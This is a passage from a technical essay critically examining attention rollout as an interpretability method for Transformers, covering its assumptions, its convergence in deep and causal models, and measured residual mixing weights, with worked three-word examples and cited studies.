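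Some versions also start the multiplication at a later layer, which InterpretDL offers as an option. Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024), in *SkipPLUS*, found that starting later made a related method much less noisy on images, although the best starting layer was hard to choose. They also note that some methods drop the identity matrix or stop rescaling the rows. Without rescaling, multiplying many small numbers can bring every value close to zero and leave an almost empty map. Ordinary rollout avoids this because the rows of each matrix sum to 1, and so do the rows of their product.

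A simpler alternative is to average the maps of all the layers instead of multiplying them, which is one of several kinds of pooling in *Diffusion Instruction Tuning* (2025). That paper also uses the name "attention flow" for a different method, which multiplies or adds the maps cell by cell and doesn't compute a maximum flow. A cell-by-cell product combines the weight of "slept" on "cat" in layer 2 only with the weight for the same pair of words in layer 1, so it leaves out paths through other words.

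These choices matter even in the three-word example:

| Method, row for "slept" | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention, layer 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Average of both layers | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Cell-by-cell product, rescaled | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Rollout | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.44 |
| Rollout, starting at layer 2 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Rollout without the identity | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
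| Flow | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Every word ranks first in at least one row. Removing only the identity matrix from rollout moves "the" from last place to first, with three quarters of the total. A caption with only the name "attention rollout" therefore omits details that can change which word is highlighted.

Some recent image models use rollout in training. *Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* computes its training loss from the rollout map, aiming to give the model human-like attention biases. *SWAM* (2026) speeds up a Vision Transformer by merging patches, from 196 down to 100 in three stages, and uses rollout to train the part that scores each patch's importance at the first stage. A wrong rollout score there can affect which patches the model merges, as well as how a heat map looks.

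## What does each step of rollout assume, and does it hold?

Rollout replaces every layer of a Transformer with one table, 0.5W + 0.5I. We can see how much this leaves out by writing the two calculations side by side. If x₁, x₂ and so on are the vectors that enter a layer, the attention part of the layer and its residual connection compute

new vector at *i* = xᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ αʰᵢⱼ fₕ(xⱼ)

where αʰᵢⱼ is the weight that head *h* gives from position *i* to position *j*, and fₕ turns a vector into what that head copies from it. Normalisation and the MLP then change the result. Rollout computes

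new vector at *i* = ½ xᵢ + ½ Σⱼ (average of αʰᵢⱼ over the heads) xⱼ

and stops there. To treat the two as equivalent, we have to assume that fₕ makes no difference, that the heads are interchangeable, that attention and the residual connection count half each, and that the MLP and normalisation leave the shares alone. Using the result to explain an output takes two further assumptions: contributions only add up, and one picture serves every output.

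*Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws of GAE* (2026) describes rollout as essentially a simplified model. Rola's mathematical analysis, *An equality condition for the Dobrushin bound on attention rollout* (2026), lists much the same assumptions and calls them "choices, not theorems". Some of these choices differ much more than others from what trained models do.

### A weight is a share of information

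A head multiplies each attended vector by its value matrix and the weighted sum by its slice of the output projection. The projection is linear, so we can apply it to each token before summing and get the same result:

head output at *i* = αᵢ₁ f(x₁) + αᵢ₂ f(x₂) + …, with f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here W_V is the value matrix, W_O is the slice of the output projection, and b_V is a constant that some models add. Position *j* contributes the vector αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ), whose length is the attention weight times the length of f(xⱼ). The weights therefore give the right proportions only if f(xⱼ) has about the same length for every token.

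*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths in BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths typically varied by about 22% around the average. In the most variable head, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

For ordinary words, vector length is nearly unrelated to attention weight (rank correlation −0.06), so differences in length mostly add noise to an attention map. The correlation is stronger for periods and commas (−0.25), [CLS] (−0.34) and [SEP] (−0.69). When a head gives [SEP] a large weight, the vector it copies is usually short, which largely offsets the weight. This supports Clark and colleagues' view that attention to [SEP] is a way of doing nothing. Kobayashi and colleagues also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, but not smaller attention weights.

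Rollout counts this attention in full. Over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to [SEP], so in those layers rollout assigns more than a quarter of the new vectors to a token from which the heads copy little. In the more extreme case of the invented head, the weight on the start marker was 0.97 and the marker's value vector was zero, so rollout would attribute 0.485 of the new vector to a token that contributed nothing.

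The lengths also gave better results outside BERT, in a German–English translation model, where Kobayashi and colleagues used them to pair source and target words more accurately than others had with attention weights.

### Changes that have no effect

Even with the right lengths, part of an attention map may have no effect on the head's output. Suppose layer 2 of the three-word example has a single head whose value vectors have one entry each: 1 for "the", 2 for "cat" and 3 for "slept". The row for "slept" has weights (0.1, 0.8, 0.1), so the head outputs 0.1 + 1.6 + 0.3 = 2. With weights of (0.45, 0.10, 0.45), it would also output 0.45 + 0.20 + 1.35 = 2.

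The rest of the network receives the same number either way, but rollout changes from (0.265, 0.295, 0.44) to about (0.32, 0.10, 0.58), and "cat" drops from second place to last.

Brunner and colleagues proved that different attention weights can generally produce the same head output when the input has at least two more tokens than a value vector has entries. A row then has more adjustable weights than the output has entries. BERT's value vectors have 64 entries, so with 512 tokens there are at least 447 independent directions in which we could shift a row's weights slightly without changing the head's output.

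Their remedy, effective attention, subtracts the part of each row that has no effect on the output. In the example, both sets of weights reduce to the same effective attention, (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These numbers don't sum to 1, and in other cases some are negative, so we can't read them as shares. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a different reduction that keeps each row a probability distribution.

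On Wikipedia passages, effective attention equals raw attention for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and resembles it less as inputs get longer. The peak at [SEP] in BERT's middle layers disappears in effective attention. This agrees with the measurements of vector length, although the two methods work differently.

Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that Brunner and colleagues' proof covers only the step from weights to output. A head also has to compute its weights from queries and keys, and short key vectors limit which weights it can produce. A real head may therefore be unable to produce some of the alternative weights that would give the same output. Bhardwaj and colleagues conclude that attention weights are closer to unique than Brunner and colleagues had suggested, but still not reliably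 so.

Their objection is a good answer to the claim that a head could just as well have had a different map, but it doesn't help rollout much. Part of the map has no effect whether or not the head could have produced an alternative, and rollout multiplies that part along with the rest.

### The heads are interchangeable

Abnar and Zuidema average the heads "for simplicity", which in BERT-base gives each of a layer's twelve heads a weight of one twelfth. Voita and colleagues objected that averaging assumes all heads are equally important. *EEGChaT* (2025), which uses rollout to select useful channels in recordings from electrodes in the brain, makes the same objection. The assumption is hard to believe, because in the pruning experiments a translation model performed almost as well after most of its encoder heads were removed.

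The average can also describe a pattern that no head has. Suppose "cat" and "slept" each attend only to themselves in one head and only to each other in another. Every weight in the average is then 0.5, so both positions appear to receive the same mixture, although neither head mixes anything. More generally, Rola notes that the largest difference between two rows of the average map can't exceed the average of the heads' largest differences, so averaging can make positions look more alike than they are in the individual heads, but not less.

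A further problem appears when rollout multiplies the averages of two layers. Take two layers with two heads each, and leave out the residual connection to keep the numbers simple:

| Head | Row | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head A | cat | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, head B | cat | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 2, head C | slept | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, head D | slept | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In layer 1, head A wrote information from "the" into the vector at "cat", and head B wrote information from "slept" into it. In layer 2, the attention from "slept" to "cat", averaged over the heads, is 0.5. Rollout splits this evenly between "the" and "slept", 0.25 each.

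But a head's value matrix compresses the vector at each position (from 768 entries to 64 in BERT-base), so the head reads only part of it. If head C reads only the part that head A wrote, everything it copies from "cat" originally comes from "the". If it reads only the part that head B wrote, everything it copies from "cat" originally comes from "slept". The four attention maps are the same in both cases, so rollout gives the same even split.

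Multiplying the average attention matrices of two layers gives the same result as averaging the products over all pairs of a lower head and an upper head. BERT-base has 144 such pairs for each pair of neighbouring layers, and rollout weights them all equally, even those where the upper head reads none of the lower head's output. The circuit for "Mary" and "John" in GPT-2 small depends on particular heads reading the output of particular earlier heads, and averaging removes the information about which heads those are.

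*EEGChaT* computes a separate rollout for each head. This avoids averaging the heads, but it chains each head to the head with the same number in the next layer, and the two may be unrelated.

### Attention and the residual connection count half each

Rollout's factor of one half would be right if the vector that attention adds were about as long as the old vector it is added to. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, checked this by splitting each new vector into the part that comes from other positions and the part that comes from its own. They define the mixing ratio as

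mixing ratio = length of the part from other positions / (that length + length of the part from its own position)

The table gives the average over all tokens and layers on Wikipedia text, calculated in five ways.

| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the copied vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and residual, half each (as in rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
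| Lengths, with the residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| Lengths, with the residual connection and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

On this measure, rollout overstates each layer's mixing by a factor of about 2.6 in BERT-base and 3 in RoBERTa-base, a version of BERT that was trained differently.

The vectors that attention adds are short for two reasons. In the larger models, the value and output matrices tend to shrink the vectors they multiply, and much of the attention goes to tokens whose vectors are short. Normalisation then reduces attention's contribution a little further.

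We can turn the result into a mixing weight λ, the share that a layer's matrix λW + (1 − λ)I gives to attention. BERT's attention weights alone give a ratio of 97.1%, so a λ of about 0.19 would bring the ratio down to 18.8%. In the three-word example, the choice of λ has a large effect on the row for "slept":

| λ | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (attention only) | 0.76 | 0.18 | 0.06 |
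| 0.5 (rollout) | 0.265 | 0.295 | 0.44 |
| 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.75 |

Between λ = 1 and λ = 0.5, the ranking reverses completely. The order stays the same from 0.5 to 0.2, but "cat" goes from barely ahead of "the" to more than twice its share. Rollout's value of 0.5 is also close to where the order changes in this example, since "the" overtakes "cat" at any λ above about 0.55.

The difference builds up over layers. A path that stays on the residual connection through all 12 layers of BERT-base has a weight of 0.5¹² in rollout, or about 0.02%. With λ = 0.2, the same path has a weight of 0.8¹², or about 7%.

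Replacing 0.5 with 0.2 everywhere would also be wrong, because the ratio varies from token to token, ranging from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. It is usually higher in early layers than in late ones, and in the middle and deep layers it is higher for masked words, which the model can only fill in from context. The average also varies with model size and is 37% in a very small BERT and 15% in BERT-large. Rola mentions that the residual connection's share isn't literally one half in DINOv2, a family of image models that multiplies each part of a layer's output by learned factors.

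A vector's length is an imperfect measure of its importance, because even a short vector added to another can determine the output if later heads read exactly the entries it changes. The 18.8% is therefore good evidence that one half doesn't describe the vectors correctly, but it doesn't show that context is responsible for only 18.8% of what BERT does.

### The MLP and normalisation leave the shares unchanged

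The MLP can't bring in information from other positions, but its input vector already contains contributions from several words, and the MLP can strengthen some and weaken others.

Suppose the vector at "slept" is (3, 2), where the 3 comes from "cat" and the 2 from "the". If the MLP zeroes the first entry and triples the second, it outputs (0, 6). The residual connection then adds the original vector, which gives (3, 8). Most of the vector now comes from "the" instead of "cat".

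Normalisation can also shift the shares. Dividing a whole vector by its size scales every word's contribution by the same factor, so the shares stay the same. But the layer then multiplies each entry by its own learned number, which gives a larger share to words whose contributions lie mostly in the entries multiplied by large numbers.

*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) extended the measurement of lengths to the whole layer. This was difficult because the MLP's activation function isn't linear. For example, if an entry receives 5 from "cat" and −3 from "the", an activation that sets negative numbers to zero outputs 2. Applied to each word's contribution separately, it would output 5 and 0, which add up to 5 instead of 2.

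They solved this with integrated gradients, which divides a function's output among its inputs by adding up the gradient along a straight line from zero to the actual input. For a single entry, this amounts to multiplying every word's contribution by the same factor, the activation's output divided by its input. In the example the factor is 2/2 = 1, so the contributions stay at 5 for "cat" and −3 for "the". Because the factor differs from entry to entry, the activation can change each word's share of the whole vector.

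They then compared the map of contributions before and after each component, measuring the change as 1 minus the rank correlation. Averaged over layers, the MLP changed the map by 0.21 in BERT-base and 0.15 in GPT-2, while normalisation changed it by 0.27 and 0.38. The word pairs that MLPs strengthened most were often parts of the same word or expression, so the changes don't look random.

However, the components partly undo each other's changes. In most layers, the residual connection adds back an old vector more than twice as long as the MLP's output. Much of the MLP's effect also depends on a few entries with extreme values, which normalisation then scales down. When Kobayashi and colleagues ignored the 1% of entries that normalisation shrinks most, the MLP changed the map by only 0.09 in BERT and 0.02 in GPT-2.

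Leaving out both components therefore does less harm than one would expect from either figure alone, and this assumption holds up better than the one about equal halves. However, the study compares one layer at a time, while rollout multiplies the matrices from all layers, so small errors may grow. The study's two left-to-right models, GPT-2 and OPT, also have only about 120 million parameters each.

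### Contributions only add up

Every entry in rollout's matrices is zero or positive, so adding a path never lowers a word's total. The actual contributions are vectors, which can cancel. If a head in layer 1 adds (2, 0) from "the" to the vector at "slept", and a head in layer 2 adds (−2, 0) from the same word, the two contributions sum to zero, but rollout still adds the weights of both paths to the total for "the".

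Rollout doesn't distinguish heads that lower a word's score from heads that raise it. GPT-2's negative name movers lower the score of the name they attend to, but in rollout their attention raises that name's share. In a film review with the phrase "not good", rollout might give "not" a large share, but it can't show that "not" reverses the effect of "good".

Replacing weights with lengths doesn't solve this problem, since a length can't be negative either. The mixing ratio partly solves it by adding up the vectors from all the other positions before measuring the length, so contributions that cancel lower the ratio. But a map with one length per cell still shows two bright cells for two words whose contributions cancel.

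Effective attention weights can be negative, and Brunner and colleagues suggest that the signs may carry useful information. But a negative weight only means that the head subtracts a word's value vector. Whether this raises or lowers a particular output's score depends on all the later computation in the model.

### One picture serves every output

Rollout never uses the classifier, so its map is the same for every class. Suppose the final vector is (3, 3), where one patch of a photograph contributed the first entry and another patch contributed the second. If the score for "dog" is the first entry and the score for "cat" is the second, each score depends on only one patch, but rollout can at best show that both patches matter.

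This matters even more for language models, which score every token in a vocabulary of many thousands. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", we might ask why GPT-2 scores "Mary" so high, or why it doesn't score "John" higher. Rollout gives the same row for both questions, even though they have different answers.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods that score the parts of an input, defines attribution as dividing one particular score among those parts, usually by comparison with a reference input. Rollout has neither a target score nor a reference, so it isn't an attribution method by this definition. The most direct fix is to weight the attention maps by their gradients for the chosen output before multiplying them. GAE, the successor to rollout examined in *Unraveling the Real Working Mechanism and Inherent Flaws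 of GAE*, does this.

### Routing without causes

Rollout's defenders can accept most of these objections and make a weaker claim for the method. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) treat rollout as a description of how attention passes information between positions, and state that it is neither a causal explanation nor a faithful attribution of the complete model. They trained Transformers to predict people's age from blood chemistry and similar measurements, with one token per variable, and ranked the variables by their column sums in the rollout matrix.

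Rollout ranked the variables differently in trained and untrained models, so the rankings don't follow from the architecture alone. Rollout and a gradient-based method that does explain predictions agreed on some of the top variables, but only weakly on the complete ranking. Biccari and colleagues don't count the weak agreement against rollout, because they regard the two methods as answers to different questions. They also say their experiments don't establish whether the variables rollout ranks highly matter for the prediction.

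*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* takes a similar view and prefers rollout to a more elaborate method because rollout stays closest to the model's routing matrices.

This defence works well against the objections about cancellation and different outputs, because a summary of routing doesn't need to show whether a word helped or hurt, or which class it helped. The defence also makes it reasonable to leave out the MLP, since the MLP doesn't move information between positions.

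The defence is weaker for the assumptions about heads and equal halves, because these concern the routing itself. A description of how information moves should get the amount right, and rollout's figure is more than double the one measured in BERT-base. Such a description also should not connect heads that exchange nothing. As a summary of routing, rollout is only rough for the real model, though it is exact for a simplified network.

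Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions, so rollout shouldn't be rejected just for making some. Deletion tests, for instance, depend on what replaces the missing word. Rollout should be judged on whether its assumptions are close enough to true for the question at hand.

Even exact routing weights can be a poor guide to what affects the output. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (2026) studied a Transformer in which learned weights, instead of a plain sum, set how much each layer takes from earlier layers. The researchers blocked groups of these sources in turn, and blocking one group with appreciable weight had no detectable effect on the output. These weights connect layers, not words, so the result applies to attention maps only by analogy.

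## What happens to rollout in deep models and in models that read left to right?

Rollout overstates how much each layer of BERT mixes its tokens, and the error compounds as the method multiplies more layers. In a deep model, every position can end up with nearly the same rollout row, so the result barely depends on which token we examine. A causal mask makes this worse because the shared row then puts almost all of its weight on the first token.

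### Every position gets the same row

The Dobrushin coefficient measures how much the rows of a rollout matrix R still differ. For each pair of rows, add up the absolute differences between their entries (the L1 distance) and halve the result. The coefficient is the largest value over all pairs:

κ(R) = ½ × max over *i*, *k* of Σⱼ |Rᵢⱼ − Rₖⱼ|

The coefficient is 1 if two positions draw on entirely different tokens, and 0 if all positions have the same row. In the two-layer example with "the cat slept", the rollout rows after layer 1 are (1, 0, 0), (0.4, 0.6, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8). The first and third differ most, so the coefficient is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.9.

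Suppose instead that every token attends equally to all *n* tokens. Each entry of the attention matrix U is then 1/*n*, and U times U is U again. After L layers, rollout gives

(½I + ½U)ᴸ = 2⁻ᴸ I + (1 − 2⁻ᴸ) U

All rows have the same U part and differ only in which entry receives the extra 2⁻ᴸ from the identity matrix, so the coefficient is exactly 2⁻ᴸ, however long the text is. After 12 layers, the row for [CLS] differs from the row for any other token in only 1/4,096 of its weight.

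Trained heads don't attend evenly, so this need not happen in a real model. If every token attended only to itself, the coefficient would stay at 1 at every depth. Biccari and colleagues use a standard bound, which says that a layer whose average attention matrix has coefficient κ(W) has a rollout matrix with coefficient at most (1 + κ(W))/2. With κ(W) = 0.9 in each of 20 layers, the bound on the whole product is still 0.36. So we have to measure how fast the rows converge in trained models.

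Biccari and colleagues did this for their 3- to 20-layer Transformers, which predict age from blood chemistry. The table compares their results with the value for uniform attention. R² is the share of the variation in age that a model explains.

| Layers | Coefficient, trained models | Uniform attention, 2⁻ᴸ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.125 | 0.694 |
| 7 | 0.012 | 0.0078 | 0.687 |
| 11 | 0.00076 | 0.00049 | 0.692 |
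| 15 | 0.000054 | 0.000031 | 0.686 |
| 20 | 0.0000015 | 0.00000095 | 0.689 |

The coefficient falls by a factor of about 100,000 while accuracy hardly changes. The trained models also stay within a factor of two of uniform attention at every depth, so the weight of one half that rollout gives attention in each layer seems to account for most of the decline. However, Biccari and colleagues computed the coefficient for a rollout matrix averaged over the test set, and the rows for a single person may differ more. They also don't report it for untrained models, so we can't tell from their data how much training contributes.

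In the 20-layer model, rollout therefore gives practically the same answer for which variables albumin drew on as for which ones glucose drew on. The single row of weights they share does depend on training. Making that row uniform would require moving about 7% to 8% of its weight in the trained models, compared with about 1% in untrained ones, so a ranking of the 72 variables rests on fairly small departures from an even split. Rankings from models with different random starting weights had an average correlation of about 0.65 to 0.80.

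Biccari and colleagues compared these rankings with gradient-based scores from GradientExplainer, a tool that approximates SHAP, a common method based on Shapley values. At each depth, the two top-six lists shared an average of 3.0 to 4.7 variables, while two random lists would share 0.5 on average. But the rank correlation over all 72 variables was close to zero. On a second dataset, generated with ChatGPT, the two rankings agreed moderately at several depths. The results on real data come from one group of patients and three training runs per depth, so neither result is strong evidence about other models.

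### Identical rows, different vectors

Rollout's rows can become similar without the model's own vectors becoming similar. *Attention is not all you need* (Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas, 2021) proves that in a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at different positions converge extremely fast, and that residual connections and MLPs counteract this. Rollout includes a residual connection, but its rows can still converge because it fixes the connection's share at one half and ignores the MLPs.

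BERT's vectors clearly remain different from each other, because Brunner and colleagues could identify 93% of the original tokens from the vectors in its last layer. The steady accuracy of the age models is weaker evidence. Those models average the vectors of all positions before predicting, so they could perform well even if the vectors had become alike.

A small Dobrushin coefficient also doesn't show what the shared row looks like. The coefficient is zero both when every row is uniform and when every row puts all its weight on the first token. Models with a causal mask tend towards the second case.

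### With a causal mask, the first token takes over

Abnar and Zuidema warned in 2020 that rollout and flow would favour early tokens in decoders, because a causal mask lets more positions attend to an early token than to a late one. If each token attends evenly to itself and everything before it, the attention rows for "the cat slept" are (1, 0, 0), (½, ½, 0) and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) in every layer. The table shows the effect on the row for "slept", in the order "the", "cat", "slept".

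| Layers | Attention only | Rollout (half attention, half residual) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.17, 0.17, 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.61, 0.28, 0.11 | 0.32, 0.24, 0.44 |
| 6 | 0.97, 0.03, 0.001 | 0.73, 0.18, 0.09 |
| 12 | 0.9995, 0.0005, 0.000002 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.01 |
| 24 | almost 1, 0, 0 | 0.998, 0.002, 0.0001 |

No head in this model gives extra weight to "the", and the calculation doesn't depend on which words are in the sentence. Yet after 12 layers, rollout attributes 94% of the vector at "slept" to "the", a result that the residual connection only delays.

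Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved that this concentration on the first token happens with any causal softmax attention if the model has no residual connections and its weight matrices stay within certain bounds. Softmax weights are always positive, so under these conditions every position gives the first token at least a fixed share ε of its attention in every layer. The first token can attend only to itself, so a path that reaches it on the way down through the layers stays there. The total weight on all other tokens therefore shrinks by at least a fraction ε per layer.

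Going down through the layers from token 10, a path can stay at its position or move to an earlier one. Over *L* layers, the number of paths that end *x* tokens back is the binomial coefficient C(*L* − 1 + *x*, *x*). With 12 layers, 1 path ends at token 10, 12 end at token 9, 4,368 at token 5 and 167,960 at token 1. The paths have different weights, but their number strongly favors early tokens.

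We can't tell from the theorem how many layers a real model needs, because ε may be tiny. The theorem also covers other masks. If each token can attend only to a window of recent tokens, as in most layers of Muse Glimmer, the weight still converges to the first token of the whole text, but more slowly, because each layer can move it back by only one window. If all tokens can attend to a prefix made up of the first several tokens, the prefix tokens share the weight.

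### The mask and attention sinks are separate causes

Multiplying the layers' attention matrices can therefore make the first token bright in a decoder's rollout map even if no head has an attention sink. A sink would already be visible in the maps of individual heads. In the example with uniform attention, "slept" gives each of the three words a third of its attention in every layer, so no map has a sink.

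Wu and colleagues connect sinks to the structural effect because the tokens that gain the most weight over many layers are also the tokens where sinks form. This overlap suggests a link, but heads learn sinks in training, while the structural effect needs only a causal mask and weights above zero. A gate that removes sinks would therefore slow the convergence of rollout without stopping it.

In most current decoders, the two effects combine. Qiu and colleagues found that, in a language model without gates, an average of 46.7% of attention went to the first token. If that share held for every row in every layer, rollout would move 0.5 × 0.467, or about 23%, of the remaining weight to the first token in each layer. After 24 layers, the first token would have 99.8% of the total.

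Deleting the first token's column and rescaling the rest only moves the bias to the second token, "cat". In the 12-layer row above, "cat" would then have 86% of what is left, and after 24 layers it would have 97%.

### Positional encodings pull the other way

The calculations so far leave out positional encodings, which represent each token's position. Many of these encodings give recent tokens more weight. ALiBi, for instance, subtracts a penalty *m* from a score for every token of distance, so within a single map the weight falls exponentially with distance.

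Over many layers, this preference competes with the growing number of paths to early tokens. Wu and colleagues show that without a residual connection, and up to constant factors, the combined weight of a token *x* positions back is

C(*L* − 1 + *x*, *x*) × e^(−*mx*)

after *L* layers. The first factor counts the paths, and the second is the penalty for distance. The product peaks at about *x* = (*L* − 1)/(e^*m* − 1). With *m* = 0.5, the peak is about 17 tokens back in a 12-layer model and 54 tokens back in a 36-layer model. In any single layer, the same penalty favours the current token most. A combined map can therefore highlight a region that none of the individual maps favours, for reasons that have nothing to do with the words there.

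Most current language models use rotary encoding (RoPE) instead, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Wu and colleagues find a similar trade-off with RoPE, but a weaker preference for recent tokens. They also trained small attention-only models to look up the label of an item in a list, with the correct item equally likely to be at any position. Deeper models were better at finding items near the beginning than near the end. Both encodings reduced this bias, and the ALiBi-style penalty reduced it more.

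### When does a residual connection prevent the collapse?

Measurements on real decoders don't show all the influence on the first token. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, explain the discrepancy with the residual connection. They let the mixing weight λ (attention's share) differ from layer to layer. Setting every λ to 1 gives the attention-only case, and ½ gives ordinary rollout. Under bounds similar to those of Wu and colleagues, they proved that at infinite depth all the weight ends up on the first token if the sum λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃ + … is infinite. If the sum is finite, every position keeps some weight on itself.

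The uniform causal example shows both cases. The last three columns give the row for "slept" after infinitely many layers.

| λ in layers 1, 2, 3, … | Sum | the | cat | slept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, … | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ½, ½, … (rollout) | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ⅓, ¼, … | infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ½, ¼, ⅛, … | 1 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

Any fixed share above zero leads to collapse, so replacing rollout's one half with 0.2 in every layer would only postpone it. Shares that shrink towards zero still lead to collapse if they shrink too slowly, as the third row shows.

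In the last row, the first and last words have more weight than the middle one. Herasimchyk and colleagues attribute such U-shaped profiles to the causal mask, which moves weight towards the beginning, and to the residual connection and most positional encodings, which keep it near the end. They also give a counterexample in which the middle token has the most weight, so these opposing effects don't always produce a U.

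A real model has a finite number of layers, so the sum of its shares is always finite, and we can't use the theorem to determine whether a particular model has collapsed. In practice, the size of the sum matters. With λ fixed at one half, the sum for an 80-layer model is 40, regardless of what the model has learned.

### Measuring λ

To find λ in a trained model, Herasimchyk and colleagues compare the sizes of the old vectors *x*, the vectors *a* that attention adds, and the sums *x* + *a*.

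λ = (‖x + a‖ + ‖a‖ − ‖x‖) / (2‖x + a‖)

This is a Shapley value for two players, attention and the residual connection. Attention contributes ‖a‖ on its own and ‖x + a‖ − ‖x‖ when it joins the residual connection. The formula averages these two values and divides by ‖x + a‖.

Suppose the old vector has length 10 and attention adds a vector of length 4. If both point in the same direction, the sum has length 14 and λ is 4/14, or about 0.29. If they are at right angles, λ is about 0.22. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length 6 and λ is zero. The formula thus partly accounts for cancellation, which rollout ignores. But it gives only one number for all the tokens in a layer, although Kobayashi and colleagues found that mixing in BERT varies greatly from token to token.

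### How well does the adjusted rollout predict influence?

Herasimchyk and colleagues tested three versions of rollout on ten language models with 3 to 176 billion parameters and 28 to 80 layers. They tested each model on 256-token texts from all three of their text collections. They measured actual influence as the gradient of the predicted token's probability with respect to each input token, averaged by position over many texts.

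They then computed the Wasserstein distance between each predicted profile and the measured one. This distance is how far the weight would have to move, on average, to turn one profile into the other, as a fraction of the text's length.

| Version | Mean distance to measured influence |
|---|---|
| Attention only (λ = 1) | 0.62 |
| Fixed half (λ = ½) | 0.60 |
| λ measured in each layer | 0.09 |

With λ fixed at one half, the weight was off by an average of 60% of the text's length, hardly better than with no residual connection. Rollout with measured shares was closest in all 30 settings. Blank-out gave a similar result on one of the text collections, with mean distances of 0.64, 0.63 and 0.10. The gradient and blank-out profiles differ from each other by 0.06 on average, so rollout with measured shares is fairly close to the limit of what these measurements can distinguish.

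The results depend on how λ is measured, though. When Herasimchyk and colleagues used the simpler ratio ‖a‖ / (‖x‖ + ‖a‖), the mean distance on that collection rose from 0.10 to 0.24. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, it rose from 0.12 to 0.48, not much better than the 0.60 they got with λ fixed at one half.

The fixed half also does better in some models when the texts are longer. The table gives distances on Wikipedia texts of two lengths.

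| Model | Layers | Encoding | 256 tokens: half | 256: measured λ | 2,048 tokens: half | 2,048: measured λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM-7B1 | 30 | ALiBi | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| MPT-7B | 32 | ALiBi | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| BLOOM-176B | 70 | ALiBi | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | rotary | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 80 | rotary | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 0.12 |

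In the two ALiBi models with about 30 layers, the fixed half works almost as well as the measured shares at 2,048 tokens. ALiBi's penalty keeps each step back through the text fairly short, so 30 layers are probably too few to carry most of the weight to the beginning of a long text. The fixed half still fails in the deeper ALiBi model and in both rotary models.

Herasimchyk and colleagues also altered six models by multiplying the output of every attention layer by 0.8 or 1.2, and used the adjusted rollout to predict how much influence the first and last 26 positions would gain or lose. All 24 predictions had the right direction, although in four cases the measured change was too small to rule out chance. The predicted sizes were less accurate. In MPT-7B, they predicted that weaker attention would raise the last 26 positions' share of influence by 8.9 percentage points, but it rose by only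 1.6. This test is better evidence than a match between two existing profiles, because the researchers made the predictions without measurements from the altered models.

### What the profiles leave out

These results are about positions, averaged over many texts. They don't show whether rollout highlights the right word in a particular sentence, which is what most people want from a heat map.

For the ALiBi models, Herasimchyk and colleagues removed all content from the attention scores and kept only the causal mask and the distance penalty, so the calculation uses no real attention maps. With the averaged λ values, it gives the same result for any two texts of the same length. Yet for Falcon-RW-7B, it came within 0.03 of the measured profile on one collection. A method can therefore closely predict the average influence of each position without any information about which words matter.

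For the rotary models, removing the content would also have removed the positional signal, so the researchers kept the content. They replaced the attention weights with a score for how much each token contributes after the value matrices and output projections are applied. The fixed-half version in their comparison therefore improves on ordinary rollout. They did not test the original method, with its real attention maps, in any of the 30 settings. The comparison isolates the effect of λ well, but the original method could score above or below 0.60. In models with strong sinks, the original method would probably collapse at least as quickly.

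### The bias before training

Herasimchyk and colleagues measure λ in trained models, so their profiles may reflect training as well as architecture. Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, calls their argument partly circular for this reason and starts from untrained models instead. With random weights, queries and keys are unrelated, so each token attends roughly evenly to itself and all earlier tokens, as in the three-word example.

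For long texts, Chowdhury derives a formula for this case. Let *x* be a token's position as a fraction of the text, from 0 at the beginning to 1 at the end. After *H* layers of attention without a residual connection, the density of weight at *x* is

(ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

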